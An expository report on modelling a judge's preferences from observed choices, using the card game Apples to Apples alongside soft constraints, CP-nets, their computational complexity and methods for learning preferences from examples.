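# Modelling another agent's preferences from its observed choices

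## What it means to model a judge's preferences

Preference modelling means building an explicit account of what an agent likes, usually so that someone else can predict the agent's choices or choose on its behalf. Online shops model their customers' preferences, and negotiators model those of the other side. An observer cannot see preferences directly and must infer them from behaviour, such as a purchase, a click, or a card picked up from a table.

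The party game Apples to Apples, first published in 1999, is a simple example of modelling a judge's preferences. Four to ten people play. Each player holds seven red cards, each naming a person, place, thing or event. One player judges the round and turns up a green card with an adjective on it, such as "Magical". Every other player puts one red card face down. The judge shuffles these cards to hide who played which, reads them aloud, and picks the one that goes best with the adjective. Whoever played that card wins the round, and the next player becomes judge. Editions differ in details such as hand size (Mattel's 2010 *Apples to Apples Family* deals five cards), but the judging is the same.

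The judge decides what "goes best" means. The Mattel rule sheet tells players not to worry about a perfect fit, because "Some judges will pick the funniest or most interesting Red Apple card." A good player therefore chooses a card to suit the particular judge. In Mechanics of Magic's *Critical Play*, a player describes winning a "Magical" round with "Harry Potter" because the judge was known to love fantasy novels.

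In this report, the *judge* is the agent, human or artificial, whose preferences are being modelled. The *modeller* is the agent that watches the judge and tries to work out its preferences. In the game, any player who wants to win is a modeller. The *slate* is the set of cards on the table in one round. An *observed choice* is a slate together with the card the judge picked from it. It includes the slate because the modeller learns little from "Harry Potter" winning without knowing which cards it beat.

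The slate is also not a random sample of nouns, because the other players are modelling the judge too. In another round that Mechanics of Magic describes, the adjective was "Charming", the judge liked classic literature, and all the players submitted famous romantic figures such as Romeo. Whichever card won, a modeller could have learned very little about whether this judge prefers romance to anything else, because every card was a romantic figure.

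### Preference relations and utilities

A *preference relation* is an ordering of options by how much the judge likes them. The usual construction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, starts from a single comparison, "at least as good as", written X ≽ Y. Everything else follows from it:

- The judge strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
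- X and Y tie, written X ∼ Y, when both hold.
- The judge leaves X and Y uncompared when neither holds.

A relation with no uncompared pairs is *complete*.

*Preferences* (Walsh, 2007), a set of lecture slides, uses restaurants to distinguish three cases that are easy to confuse. A diner may like Thai and Indonesian food equally, which is indifference. The diner may be unable to rank a cheap Indian meal against a fancy Thai one, because one is better on price and the other on quality, which is incomparability. Or the modeller may not yet know how the diner ranks Thai against Italian, which is incompleteness in the model and implies nothing about the diner. In Apples to Apples, the judge must pick exactly one card, so a judge who is indifferent or unable to rank the cards produces the same kind of evidence as a judge with a clear favourite.

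Modellers nearly always assume that the relation is *transitive*, meaning that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. People's preferences sometimes violate this. The standard counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker is indifferent between them, but still prefers one end of the row to the other. Modellers keep the assumption partly because measurement depends on it. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked what it could mean to assign a number to length if "longer than" were not transitive, and thought the same problem applied to "preferred to".

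The numbers in question are *utilities*. A utility function u gives each option a number such that

X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y).

Such a function exists only if the preference relation is complete and transitive, and for a finite set of cards those two conditions are also enough. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1,000, 2 and 1 represent a judge's ranking of three cards as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. When the judge leaves some pairs uncompared, a modeller can still assign numbers that match every strict preference, but in doing so also ranks the uncompared pairs.

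People sometimes use "preference" to mean more than an order. *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) distinguishes *quantitative* preferences, such as "I like this at level 10", from *qualitative* ones, such as "I like this more than that". Quantitative preferences are convenient because a computer can add them up or take the lowest, but Walsh asks what the numbers mean in his own example of Thai food at 0.8 and English food at 0.1. One answer, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, uses gambles. If a judge would give up the middle card for a coin flip between the best card and the worst, the middle card sits no more than halfway up the scale. This makes differences between utilities meaningful, as differences between temperatures are. In Apples to Apples, though, nobody offers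 the judge gambles, and a single pick is qualitative evidence, which gives an order but no distances.

Preferences can also be conditional. Rossi and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers white wine to red if the main dish is fish. In the game, a judge's preferences always depend on the adjective. A judge who thinks "Getting a shot" is a fine answer to "Terrible" may not like it for "Fun". Strictly speaking, a judge therefore has a separate preference relation over nouns for every adjective in the box.

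### What one pick reveals

Suppose the judge picks one card from a slate of n. If the pick reflects the judge's preferences, the judge likes that card at least as much as each of the others, so the modeller gains n − 1 pairwise comparisons. The modeller learns nothing about the order of the other cards. The judge may not even have ranked them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who must choose among five objects and knows which she likes best does not have to make up her mind about the other four.

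A slate of n cards contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a pick shows which card the judge prefers in only n − 1 of them. That is a fraction 2/n, which shrinks as the slate grows.

| Players | Cards on the slate | Comparisons from one pick | Pairs on the slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 36 |

A judge who ranked the whole slate would reveal their preference between every pair of cards. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) gives the formula for the general case, in which the judge names the top m of k cards in order and the modeller can extract m(2k − m − 1)/2 comparisons. A single pick (m = 1) yields k − 1. With four cards, a single pick yields three comparisons and a full ranking yields six.

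A judge who likes two cards equally still has to pick one, so a pick is evidence only that the judge likes the chosen card at least as much as the others. A modeller who records it as strictly better has added an assumption.

Picking one card from a slate of n implies n − 1 comparisons, but these are not independent pieces of evidence. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) studies judges whose liking for each card varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and who pick the card they like most at the time. If the judge happened to like the winner more than usual, that one fluctuation helped it beat every rival. Larger slates therefore help less than the number of comparisons suggests. The paper derives an upper bound on the error in the estimated utilities when every possible slate of k cards comes up equally often and the judge follows the logit model,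 in which a card's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For a given number of picks, slate size affects the bound only through the factor 1/(1 − 1/k)². Going from three cards to nine quadruples the comparisons per pick but lowers that factor by only about 44%, from 2.25 to about 1.27.

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. Three cards lie on the table, and the modeller has given each one two scores between 0 and 1. The association score measures how closely the noun goes with the adjective, and the humour score measures how funny the pairing is.

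| Card | Association | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The judge picks B. The modeller can write down B ≽ A and B ≽ C, and has to leave A against C blank.

We learn almost nothing from the judge's choice of B over C, because B scores higher on both association and humour. Any judge who likes the two at all would prefer B, whatever the balance between them. The choice of B over A is more informative. A is by far the closer match, so a judge who cared only about association would have picked it. This judge seems to give humour a good deal of weight, but one pick cannot rule out other explanations. The judge may especially like the noun printed on B, may have misread A, or may find A much funnier than the modeller does.

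The scores might also help the modeller in every later round, by showing a general preference such as a lean towards humour. The fact that B beat A under "Magical" has no direct use once that round is over, because the adjective changes and the judge discards the cards.

### Choice as evidence

Economists arrived indirectly at the idea of treating a choice as evidence of a preference. Most nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and assumed that a person prefers whatever gives more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could measure pleasure accurately and that the social sciences should make do with orderings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this approach, now called *revealed preference*, X is at least as good as Y if the agent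 chooses X from some set that also contains Y. This is the rule used above to turn the judge's pick into comparisons. It also makes preferences testable, because some patterns of choice fit no consistent ordering.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not accepted Samuelson's view in full. One objection that matters a great deal to a modeller is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student's choice of degree reflects what the student thinks the degree will lead to. Likewise, a judge who has never heard of the person named on a red card will pass it over, which is evidence of what the judge knows but very weak evidence of what the judge likes. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next pick, but it matters more to anyone who wants to please the judge, because the judge might love the card once somebody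 explained it.

Instead of watching the judge, the modeller can ask about its preferences. Rossi and colleagues call this *elicitation* and treat it separately from learning from examples. Asking lets the modeller choose the next comparison, including the one missing from the example, A against C. The modeller can also ask about options that will never appear on any slate. A modeller who only needs the best option can stop early. In experiments that Rossi and colleagues report, a program that alternated between searching for a solution and questioning the user sometimes found one that was certain to be optimal after eliciting as little as 10% of the missing preferences.

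But questions take effort, and people may decline to answer them to protect their privacy. It is also unsettled whether an answer is a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind or one more piece of behaviour to be explained like any other. A judge who claims to value wit but always picks the most literal card gives the modeller conflicting evidence, and the game awards points based on the picks.

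In practice, observing a judge and querying one overlap a little. A player in Apples to Apples mostly observes, but one card on each slate is the player's own. Submitting an odd card to see whether the judge picks it is a way of querying the judge, though the player will probably lose the round.

### Representing, filling in, acting

Rossi and colleagues end their survey by saying that artificial characters that deal with people will need to "extract, model, and handle humans' preferences". These are separate tasks, and a method that does one well may not help with the others.

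Modelling a judge's preferences, in this sense, means choosing a form in which to write them down. The naive form is a complete ranking of the nouns for each adjective. Mattel's 2010 edition has 375 nouns and 125 adjectives, which makes 70,125 pairs of nouns per adjective and nearly 8.8 million in all. A round has at most six players, so it yields at most four comparisons, and no one will fill in such a table by watching people play. A weighted sum of association and humour needs only two numbers per judge, which a few rounds might be enough to estimate roughly. However, it rules out some possible judges, such as one who wants jokes for gloomy adjectives and accuracy for cheerful ones.

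Extracting means finding the weights or rankings, in the chosen form, that best account for the picks so far. Handling means acting on the result. A player has to choose a card from their hand without seeing what the others will submit, so they need to estimate each card's chance of coming top. Picks reveal little about the order of the cards at the bottom of the judge's ranking, but that order hardly matters for this estimate.

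The Mentored Undergraduate Research Challenge, in which undergraduates do research under a mentor for a semester or a summer, had "Playing Word Association Games" as its 2025 topic. According to AI Matters' *Mentored Undergraduate Research Challenge* (2025), participants asked how AI systems can choose words that go together and also suit the interests and personalities of the other players. Five teams finished. The references in the 2024 call for entries include a rule sheet for Apples to Apples and a 2011 chapter by Rossi, Venable and Walsh, "Preference modeling and reasoning". The three researchers' 2008 survey uses laptops, university timetables and lunch as its examples. A lunch with a choice of main course and wine has the same structure as a card with an association score and a humour score, because each has several features and a person cares about the combination. The survey offers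 two main tools for writing such preferences down compactly, soft constraints for quantitative preferences and CP-nets for qualitative and conditional ones.

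## How Rossi, Venable and Walsh represent preferences

Rossi, Venable and Walsh published *A Short Introduction to Preferences* in 2011. Its chapter "Preference modeling and reasoning" concentrates on the same two tools as their 2008 survey, soft constraints and CP-nets. Both tools build a large preference relation from small statements about features, such as the wine or the main course.

### Where ordinary constraints fail

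Soft constraints grew out of constraint programming, a branch of AI that solves problems such as scheduling and vehicle routing. The user lists variables, the values each can take, and constraints that allow some combinations of values and forbid the rest. A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy every constraint.

Rossi and colleagues use a university timetable to show the limits of hard constraints. A teacher cannot teach two classes at once, and a class of 200 cannot fit in a room for 50. These are requirements, whereas a teacher's wish to keep Fridays free and the university's wish to use small rooms where it can are preferences. If the timetabler enters the preferences as constraints, there may be no timetable that satisfies them all, in which case the solver returns nothing, even when a workable timetable would only require one teacher to give up one Friday. If the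 timetabler leaves the preferences out, the solver treats a timetable that respects them all as no better than one that ignores them all.

A card player who models the judge with ordinary constraints has the same problem. Suppose the player requires a winning card to fit the adjective closely and be funny. In the earlier example, card A fits but is not funny, card B is funny but fits loosely, and card C is neither funny nor a close fit. No card meets both constraints, but the judge has to pick one.

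### Soft constraints and semirings

A soft constraint gives each combination of values a level of satisfaction, while an ordinary constraint only allows or forbids it. The modeller must decide how to compare levels and how to combine the levels an option gets from several constraints.

In the early 1990s researchers proposed several answers, each with its own theory. Stefano Bistarelli, Ugo Montanari and Francesca Rossi put them under one roof in 1995. As Bistarelli and Rossi, in *Semiring-based soft constraints*, explain, the aim was to prove properties once and let every variant inherit them. Their structure, a *c-semiring*, has five parts:

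⟨A, +, ×, ⊥, ⊤⟩

A is the set of levels, ⊥ is the worst level and ⊤ the best. The symbols + and × need not mean ordinary addition and multiplication. The operation + defines the order on levels, with a ≤ b exactly when a + b = b, and × combines levels.

Both operations are commutative and associative, so the order in which a solver processes the constraints makes no difference to the result. In addition, a + a = a, a + ⊥ = a and a + ⊤ = ⊤, while a × ⊤ = a and a × ⊥ = ⊥. Finally, × distributes over +. One important consequence takes a single line to prove:

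(a × b) + a = (a × b) + (a × ⊤) = a × (b + ⊤) = a × ⊤ = a

This means a × b ≤ a, by the definition of the ordering. Taking another constraint into account can therefore only lower an option's level or leave it unchanged.

Different choices of levels and operations give the familiar kinds of constraint:

| Kind | Levels | + | × | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | false, true | or | and | false | true |
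| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | maximum | minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic | 0 to 1 | maximum | product | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | costs from 0 to +∞ | minimum | sum | +∞ | 0 |

With fuzzy constraints, an option is as good as its worst feature. With weighted constraints, each violation has a penalty, and the best option has the lowest total. With probabilistic constraints, each constraint has some probability of being present in the real problem, and the best option has the highest joint probability, assuming that the constraints are independent. Lexicographic constraints also fit the framework, and refine fuzzy constraints by breaking ties.

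Some levels can be incomparable. For example, a modeller could use pairs of numbers, one for price and one for quality, and count one pair as better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The cheap Indian meal and the fancy Thai one from Walsh's slides would then be incomparable, as the diner wanted.

### Planning a lunch

Rossi and colleagues illustrate fuzzy constraints with someone deciding what to have for lunch, when to have it and when to go swimming. There are four variables with two values each, which makes 16 possible plans. Three constraints each link two variables:

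| Main course and wine | Level | Main course and lunch time | Level | Lunch time and swim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish, white | 1 | fish, noon | 1 | noon, 2pm | 1 |
| fish, red | 0.8 | fish, 1pm | 0.8 | noon, 3pm | 1 |
| meat, red | 0.7 | meat, 1pm | 1 | 1pm, 3pm | 1 |
| meat, white | 0.3 | meat, noon | 0.8 | 1pm, 2pm | 0 |

Fish with white wine at noon and a swim at 3pm scores min(1, 1, 1) = 1, the highest possible level. Meat with red wine at 1pm and a swim at 3pm scores min(0.7, 1, 1) = 0.7. The 0 in the last row works as an ordinary constraint, since any plan with lunch at 1pm and a swim at 2pm scores 0 whatever the meal.

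Taking the minimum discards information. Suppose a plan combines meat with white wine and a swim at 3pm. With lunch at noon it scores min(0.3, 0.8, 1) = 0.3, and with lunch at 1pm it scores min(0.3, 1, 1) = 0.3. The later lunch is better on one constraint and no worse on the others, but the low score for the wine determines both results. Researchers call this the *drowning effect*. Rossi and colleagues think this pessimistic approach can be useful or even necessary in medicine and aerospace, where one bad component can ruin everything, but that it is too pessimistic in some other cases.

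Lexicographic constraints deal with it by keeping all the levels. The solver sorts each plan's levels from worst to best, which gives (0.3, 0.8, 1) for the noon lunch and (0.3, 1, 1) for the later one. It then compares the two lists at the first place where they differ, and ranks the later lunch higher because 1 is greater than 0.8.

The choice of × can reverse a preference as well as break ties. Suppose one plan is fish with red wine at 1pm and another is meat with red wine at 1pm, both with a swim at 3pm. The fish plan has levels 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and the meat plan has 0.7, 1 and 1. If × is the minimum, fish is preferred by 0.8 to 0.7, but if × is multiplication, meat is preferred by 0.7 to 0.64. Two modellers who agree on every number in the table can therefore predict opposite choices, so the rule for combining levels is a claim about the judge, just as the levels are.

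### CP-nets

A modeller has no obvious source for a number like 0.7. In *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences*, Domshlak, Prestwich, Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2006) point out that people find it more natural to say they prefer red wine to white than to give red 0.7 and white 0.4. Conditional preference networks (CP-nets) work from comparisons of this kind instead of numbers.

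The statements are read *ceteris paribus*, meaning all else being equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were shopping for furniture that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

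To build a CP-net, the modeller takes each feature in turn and asks which other features affect the judge's preference over its values. Those are its *parents*. The modeller then writes a table that ranks the feature's values once for every combination of the parents' values. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the graph. Behind the graph lies an assumption of independence. Let x₁ and x₂ be two values of a feature, z the values of its parents, and y₁ and y₂ any two settings of everything else. Then

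x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z exactly when x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

In words, once the parents are fixed, nothing else can change the ranking. The lunch looks like this as a CP-net:

| Feature | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish ≻ meat |
| Swim | none | 3pm ≻ 2pm |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white ≻ red; with meat, red ≻ white |
| Lunch time | main course | with fish, noon ≻ 1pm; with meat, 1pm ≻ noon |

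Six rankings cover 16 plans, and the difference grows quickly as features are added. With 20 two-valued features, each with no more than two parents, a judge has to give at most 80 rankings to cover 1,048,576 options.

A table ranks two plans directly only if they differ in one feature. To compare other plans, the modeller looks for a chain of *worsening flips*, each of which changes one feature to a value that the judge likes less given its parents. One plan is better than another exactly when such a chain leads from it to the other. Here is one:

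1. fish, white wine, noon, swim at 3pm
2. fish, red wine, noon, swim at 3pm
3. fish, red wine, 1pm, swim at 3pm
4. meat, red wine, 1pm, swim at 3pm
5. meat, white wine, 1pm, swim at 3pm
6. meat, white wine, noon, swim at 3pm
7. meat, white wine, noon, swim at 2pm

Each plan is better than all the plans below it. The third has fish with the wrong wine at the wrong time, but it beats the fourth, where the wine and time both suit the meat. Nobody told the modeller that the main course matters more than the wine. This priority follows from the *ceteris paribus* reading, under which "fish is better than meat" applies even when the wine is red. Boutilier and colleagues call this priority of parents over children somewhat surprising, and it is worth checking with the judge, because many people who prefer fish to meat would still choose steak if the only wine was red.

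Other pairs have no chain between them in either direction. One such pair is the fourth plan and a perfect fish lunch followed by a swim at 2pm. The fish plan has the better main course, but the meat plan has the better swim time. No worsening flip turns meat into fish or 2pm into 3pm, so the CP-net doesn't rank either plan above the other. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 plans, it orders 86 and leaves 34 unordered.

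### When preferences run in a circle

Some sensible preferences can be expressed only by a CP-net with a cycle. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, by Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, gives the example of a diner whose choice of dish depends on the wine and whose choice of wine depends on the dish. If the wine is red, the diner prefers meat, and if it is white, fish. If the dish is meat, the diner prefers red wine, and if it is fish, white. Each feature is the other's parent, so the arrows form a cycle. The two matched meals are best, and the two mismatched ones are worse.

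Cycles can also leave a CP-net with no best option. Apt, Rossi and Venable, in *CP-nets and Nash equilibria*, give a small example in which one feature's preferred value is always the same as the other's current value, while the other's preferred value is always different from the first's. Following the flips leads through all four options and back to the start, so every option is worse than some other. They prove that the best options of any CP-net are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which each feature is a player. These are the outcomes where no player would gain by changing its own move alone.

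An acyclic CP-net always fits at least one consistent ranking, which is a good reason to require that CP-nets be acyclic. Boutilier and colleagues do so for most of their paper. They found it hard to think of natural cyclic examples in several domains, and they note that a modeller can often merge the features in a cycle into one, so that "steak with red" becomes a single value. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that acyclic CP-nets cannot capture people's preferences even in some simple domains. With two-valued features, the rankings that fit some acyclic CP-net are an exponentially small share of all possible rankings. The wine example seems to me to support Goldsmith and colleagues, though merging features has little downside when there are only two.

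### The cost of an answer

A modeller may want to know which option the judge would like best, or which of two given options the judge would prefer. Each of the two formalisms is good for answering a different one of these questions.

With soft constraints, the modeller can easily compare two options by working out the level of each. Finding the best option is harder. It is NP-hard, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Solvers can shorten the search because adding a constraint never raises an option's level. Once a solver has found a lunch with a level of 0.8, it can discard every plan with meat and white wine, because that pair has a level of 0.3 and no choice of times can raise it.

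One pass through the graph of an acyclic CP-net, from parents to children, finds the best option by giving each feature its preferred value. For the lunch, that means fish and a 3pm swim, then white wine and noon. The pass also works when some values are already fixed. If the kitchen has run out of fish, the result is meat, red wine, 1pm and 3pm. Boutilier and colleagues describe software that lays out medical records this way. The doctor who writes the record states how its parts should appear, a reader opens or closes some of them, and the program rearranges the rest.

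Comparing two options in a CP-net is much harder, because the modeller has to find a chain of flips or show that none exists. Goldsmith and colleagues showed that for CP-nets with cycles, this is as hard as a standard form of automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions (corresponding to flips) that leads from one state to another.

| | Finding the best option | Comparing two options |
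|---|---|---|
| Soft constraints | NP-hard | linear in the number of constraints |
| Acyclic CP-net | linear in the number of features | NP-hard |
| CP-net with cycles | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

A card player has to rank the seven cards in hand, and knowing the best imaginable card for "Terrible" doesn't help a player who doesn't hold it. This favours soft constraints, although the difference only starts to matter with dozens of features, because with three or four a computer can check every chain in an instant.

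### What each can express

If only the best options matter, ordinary constraints can replace any CP-net. Domshlak and colleagues turn each statement in the CP-net into a rule that requires its top value. For the lunch, the rules are fish, a 3pm swim, "if fish, then white wine", "if meat, then red wine", and two more for the lunch time. The assignments that satisfy all the rules are exactly the CP-net's best options, even when the graph has cycles. But a modeller cannot simply add these rules to the practical restrictions. If the kitchen has no fish, no assignment satisfies both the rules and the restrictions, even though the diner would eat meat.

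Neither formalism can reproduce every ordering the other produces. In the fuzzy lunch, fish with white wine at noon scores 1 whether the swim is at 2pm or 3pm. A CP-net with strict tables cannot represent that tie, because it always ranks two options that differ in a single feature. In the other direction, no fast method can turn every CP-net into soft constraints with the same ordering unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. With such a method, a modeller could compare two options in a CP-net by translating it and working out each option's level, which would make an NP-hard problem easy.

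A slower translation exists for any consistent CP-net. It uses a single variable with a separate value for every option, so it loses the compactness that features were meant to provide.

### Approximating a CP-net with numbers

Domshlak and colleagues therefore approximate. They require the soft constraints to keep every strict preference in the CP-net and let them rank the uncompared pairs however they fall. Their first method uses weighted constraints on an acyclic CP-net:

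1. Give weight 1 to every feature that has no children.
2. Work back towards the parents. A parent's weight is the sum, over its children, of the child's weight times the number of values the child can take.
3. Charge nothing for a feature's preferred value, its weight for the next best, twice its weight for the one after, and so on.

In the lunch example, the wine, the lunch time and the swim each get weight 1. The main course gets 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. Choosing meat therefore carries a larger penalty than getting both the wine and the time wrong, which preserves the priority of parents over children.

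The next table lists six plans from best to worst according to the CP-net, with their penalties and their levels in the fuzzy version:

| Plan | Penalty | Fuzzy level |
|---|---|---|
| fish, white, noon, 3pm | 0 | 1 |
| fish, red, 1pm, 3pm | 2 | 0.8 |
| meat, red, 1pm, 3pm | 4 | 0.7 |
| meat, red, 1pm, 2pm | 5 | 0 |
| meat, red, noon, 2pm | 6 | 0.7 |
| meat, white, noon, 2pm | 7 | 0.3 |

The penalties rise from each plan to the next, as they should, but the fuzzy levels do not fall throughout. Rossi and colleagues present their fuzzy version of the lunch problem as an approximation of the CP-net, but it reverses the order of the fourth and fifth plans. This happens because the fuzzy version assigns 0 to swimming at 2pm after lunch at 1pm, while the CP-net has no link between lunch and swimming. The fuzzy version is therefore better read as a similar problem than as a faithful translation.

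Even the faithful penalties rank options that the judge never compared. The perfect fish lunch with a 2pm swim has a penalty of 1 and the perfect meat lunch with a 3pm swim has a penalty of 4, so the weighted version puts the fish well ahead. The CP-net does not rank that pair, and someone who cares more about the swim might choose the meat.

Domshlak and colleagues' second method gives each plan a string of digits, one per feature, with parents placed before their children, and compares strings at the first digit that differs. The main course and the swim are unrelated, so their order is arbitrary, but it changes the ranking. With the main course first, the fish plan's string is 1011 and the meat plan's is 0111, so the fish plan ranks higher. With the swim first, the fish plan's string is 0111 and the meat plan's is 1011, so the meat plan ranks higher.

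If we use both methods together and rank two options only when the methods don't contradict each other, some of the pairs that the CP-net leaves unranked stay unranked. The result is closer to the CP-net than either method's alone, and comparing options still takes little computation.

### Likes as well as dislikes

Soft constraints handle dislikes better than likes, because combining preference levels can never produce a higher one. Someone who likes fish and likes white wine should be happier with both than with either alone, but no c-semiring allows that. Preferences that include both likes and dislikes are called *bipolar*.

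In *Bipolar Preference Problems*, Bistarelli, Pini and colleagues add a second structure for likes, in which combining likes raises the level. Indifference is both the best negative level and the worst positive one. Another operation, *compensation*, combines a like with a dislike and gives a result between them.

Their example is a car buyer who gives red +10, a convertible +20, a diesel engine +10 and a petrol engine 0, but gives −20 to the combination of convertible and diesel. If all the values are added, a red diesel convertible scores 40 − 20 = 20 and a red petrol convertible scores 30. If only the strongest like counts, the scores drop to 20 − 20 = 0 and 20. The red paint then adds nothing to either score, which is the drowning effect again, this time among likes.

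A modeller does not need the second structure when scores are combined by addition and have a known maximum. For example, subtracting a point for each point of humour a card lacks gives the same ranking as adding a point for each one it has. The second structure is needed when likes and dislikes combine by different rules.

### A card judge in both forms

Suppose a modeller believes that a judge prefers funny cards when the adjective is negative, plain cards when it is positive, and a close fit over a loose one in every round. Suppose also that the scores for cards A, B and C from the earlier example hold for "Terrible" too, and that any score above 0.5 counts as funny or close. Then A is plain and close, B is funny and loose, and C is plain and loose.

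As a CP-net, the model has three features. The green card fixes the tone of the adjective, which is the parent of humour:

- With a negative adjective, funny ≻ plain; with a positive one, plain ≻ funny.
- Close fit ≻ loose fit.

For "Terrible", B beats C on humour and A beats C on fit. The CP-net doesn't rank A against B, because each is better on one feature. In the earlier example the judge picked B over A, and this CP-net cannot represent that choice. The modeller could force B above A only by adding a statement that the judge sometimes prefers a loose fit to a close one, all else being equal, which is false of this judge. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that *ceteris paribus* statements do not specify trade-offs between features.

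Weighted soft constraints have to take a position. Let a plain card under a negative adjective cost 3, a funny card under a positive adjective cost 1, and a loose fit cost 1:

| Card | Penalty, negative adjective | Penalty, positive adjective |
|---|---|---|
| A (plain, close) | 3 | 0 |
| B (funny, loose) | 1 | 2 |
| C (plain, loose) | 4 | 1 |

The judge should now pick B for "Terrible" and A for a cheerful adjective. The condition is kept as a constraint linking tone to humour, just as the lunch example linked wine to the main course. But the cost of 3 is a guess. Under a negative adjective, any cost above 1 puts B ahead of A and any cost below 1 puts A ahead, so the judge's pick of B rules out costs below 1 but doesn't determine the exact number. The modeller has to estimate such numbers from many picks or ask the judge for them.

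Both versions also predict the same card every time the same slate comes up. A judge who picks B nine times out of ten and C once contradicts them, and neither version can treat the one pick of C as a mistake. Probabilistic constraints do not help, because their probabilities describe whether a constraint applies, not how consistently the judge follows it.

The modeller also has to name the features before writing any tables. A lunch already has a main course and a wine as features, but a red card has only a noun. The modeller has to decide that the relevant features are humour and fit, then score hundreds of nouns on them for each adjective. The judge who picked "Harry Potter" for "Magical" loved fantasy novels, but neither model has a feature for that.

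## Learning soft constraints and CP-nets from examples

Even when the features are settled, someone has to score the combinations of their values. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2011), in *A Short Introduction to Preferences*, give a small example with four variables, five values for each, and four constraints that each link two variables. Each constraint covers 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so the user has to provide 100 numbers. That is fewer than the 625 needed to score every option separately, but it is still a lot to ask, and a card judge in the middle of a game won't answer even one such question. The alternative is to infer the numbers from examples of what the judge likes.

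### Learning levels from rated options

A diner who has no idea what level "meat with white wine" deserves may still know how much they would enjoy a particular lunch. Rossi and Sperduti (1998), in *Learning solution preferences in constraint problems*, use those overall ratings to find the levels inside the constraints:

1. The user states the ordinary constraints, which fix the options that are possible at all.
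2. The user rates some of those options as wholes.
3. The program gives every allowed combination in every constraint a starting level.
4. It computes the level of each rated option and compares it with the user's rating.
5. It adjusts the levels inside the constraints to shrink the gap, and repeats until the computed levels match the ratings.

The adjustment uses gradient descent, which changes each number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

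In the fuzzy lunch example, a plan is as good as its worst part. Suppose the program has 0.6 for meat with white wine, 0.8 for meat at noon and 1 for noon with a 3pm swim. It rates the whole plan min(0.6, 0.8, 1) = 0.6, but the diner rates it 0.3. Only the lowest entry affects the result, so the program adjusts only that entry. If each step closes half the gap, the entry goes to 0.45, then 0.375, and continues towards 0.3.

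This works because the program happened to start with the wine as the lowest entry. If it had started with 0.8 for the wine and 0.6 for meat at noon, it would have lowered the noon entry, which is the wrong one. The diner's second rating, 0.7 for the same lunch with red wine, shows that noon cannot be the problem, but a plain version of the procedure doesn't correct the mistake. One rating pulls the noon entry down towards 0.3, the other pulls it up towards 0.7, and it settles at 0.5 with both plans off by 0.2. The wine entry never moves because it is never the lowest. The usual remedy is to start again from different values.

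Some levels cannot be learned, however many plans the diner rates. In the lunch table, meat at noon has a level of 0.8, but meat scores 0.7 with red wine and 0.3 with white, so the wine pairing always sets the minimum. Any level from 0.7 to 1 for meat at noon would produce the same ratings for all 16 plans. This does no harm while the menu stays the same, but if the restaurant adds a wine that goes perfectly with meat, the level for meat at noon could affect the ratings.

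Rossi and Sperduti (2004), in *Acquiring both constraint and solution preferences in interactive constraint systems*, make the method interactive. The user can state preferences about single constraints, whole options, or both. A fuzzy constraint solver searches a product catalogue for the best matches, and a learning module revises the constraints based on the user's reactions. As Tsouros and Stergiou (2021) summarise the process in *Learning Max-CSPs via Active Constraint Acquisition*, the program shows the user high-scoring options and the user ranks them. This focuses the user's effort near the top of the ranking, where it matters most for finding a good product.

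Tsouros and Stergiou ask the judge to compare options, which they consider easier than rating them. The judge has a list of wishes and prefers whichever option satisfies more of them. The program describes a house, then describes it again with an extra detail such as a parking spot. If the judge prefers the longer description, the extra detail helps to satisfy a wish. In their worked example, with eight variables and 28 candidate constraints, 11 comparisons locate one of the judge's two real constraints and eliminate 16 false ones. The method assumes that every answer is correct. It also assumes that the judge is indifferent between a house without parking and a house whose description doesn't mention parking, which would be odd.

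### Leaving some preferences blank

A modeller who only wants to find the best option can often leave many of the values missing. Rossi and colleagues call an option *possibly optimal* if it is best under at least one way of filling in the missing values, and *necessarily optimal* if it is best under all of them. At least one option is always possibly optimal, but there may be no necessarily optimal option. In that case the program requests missing values one at a time, checking after each, until it finds one.

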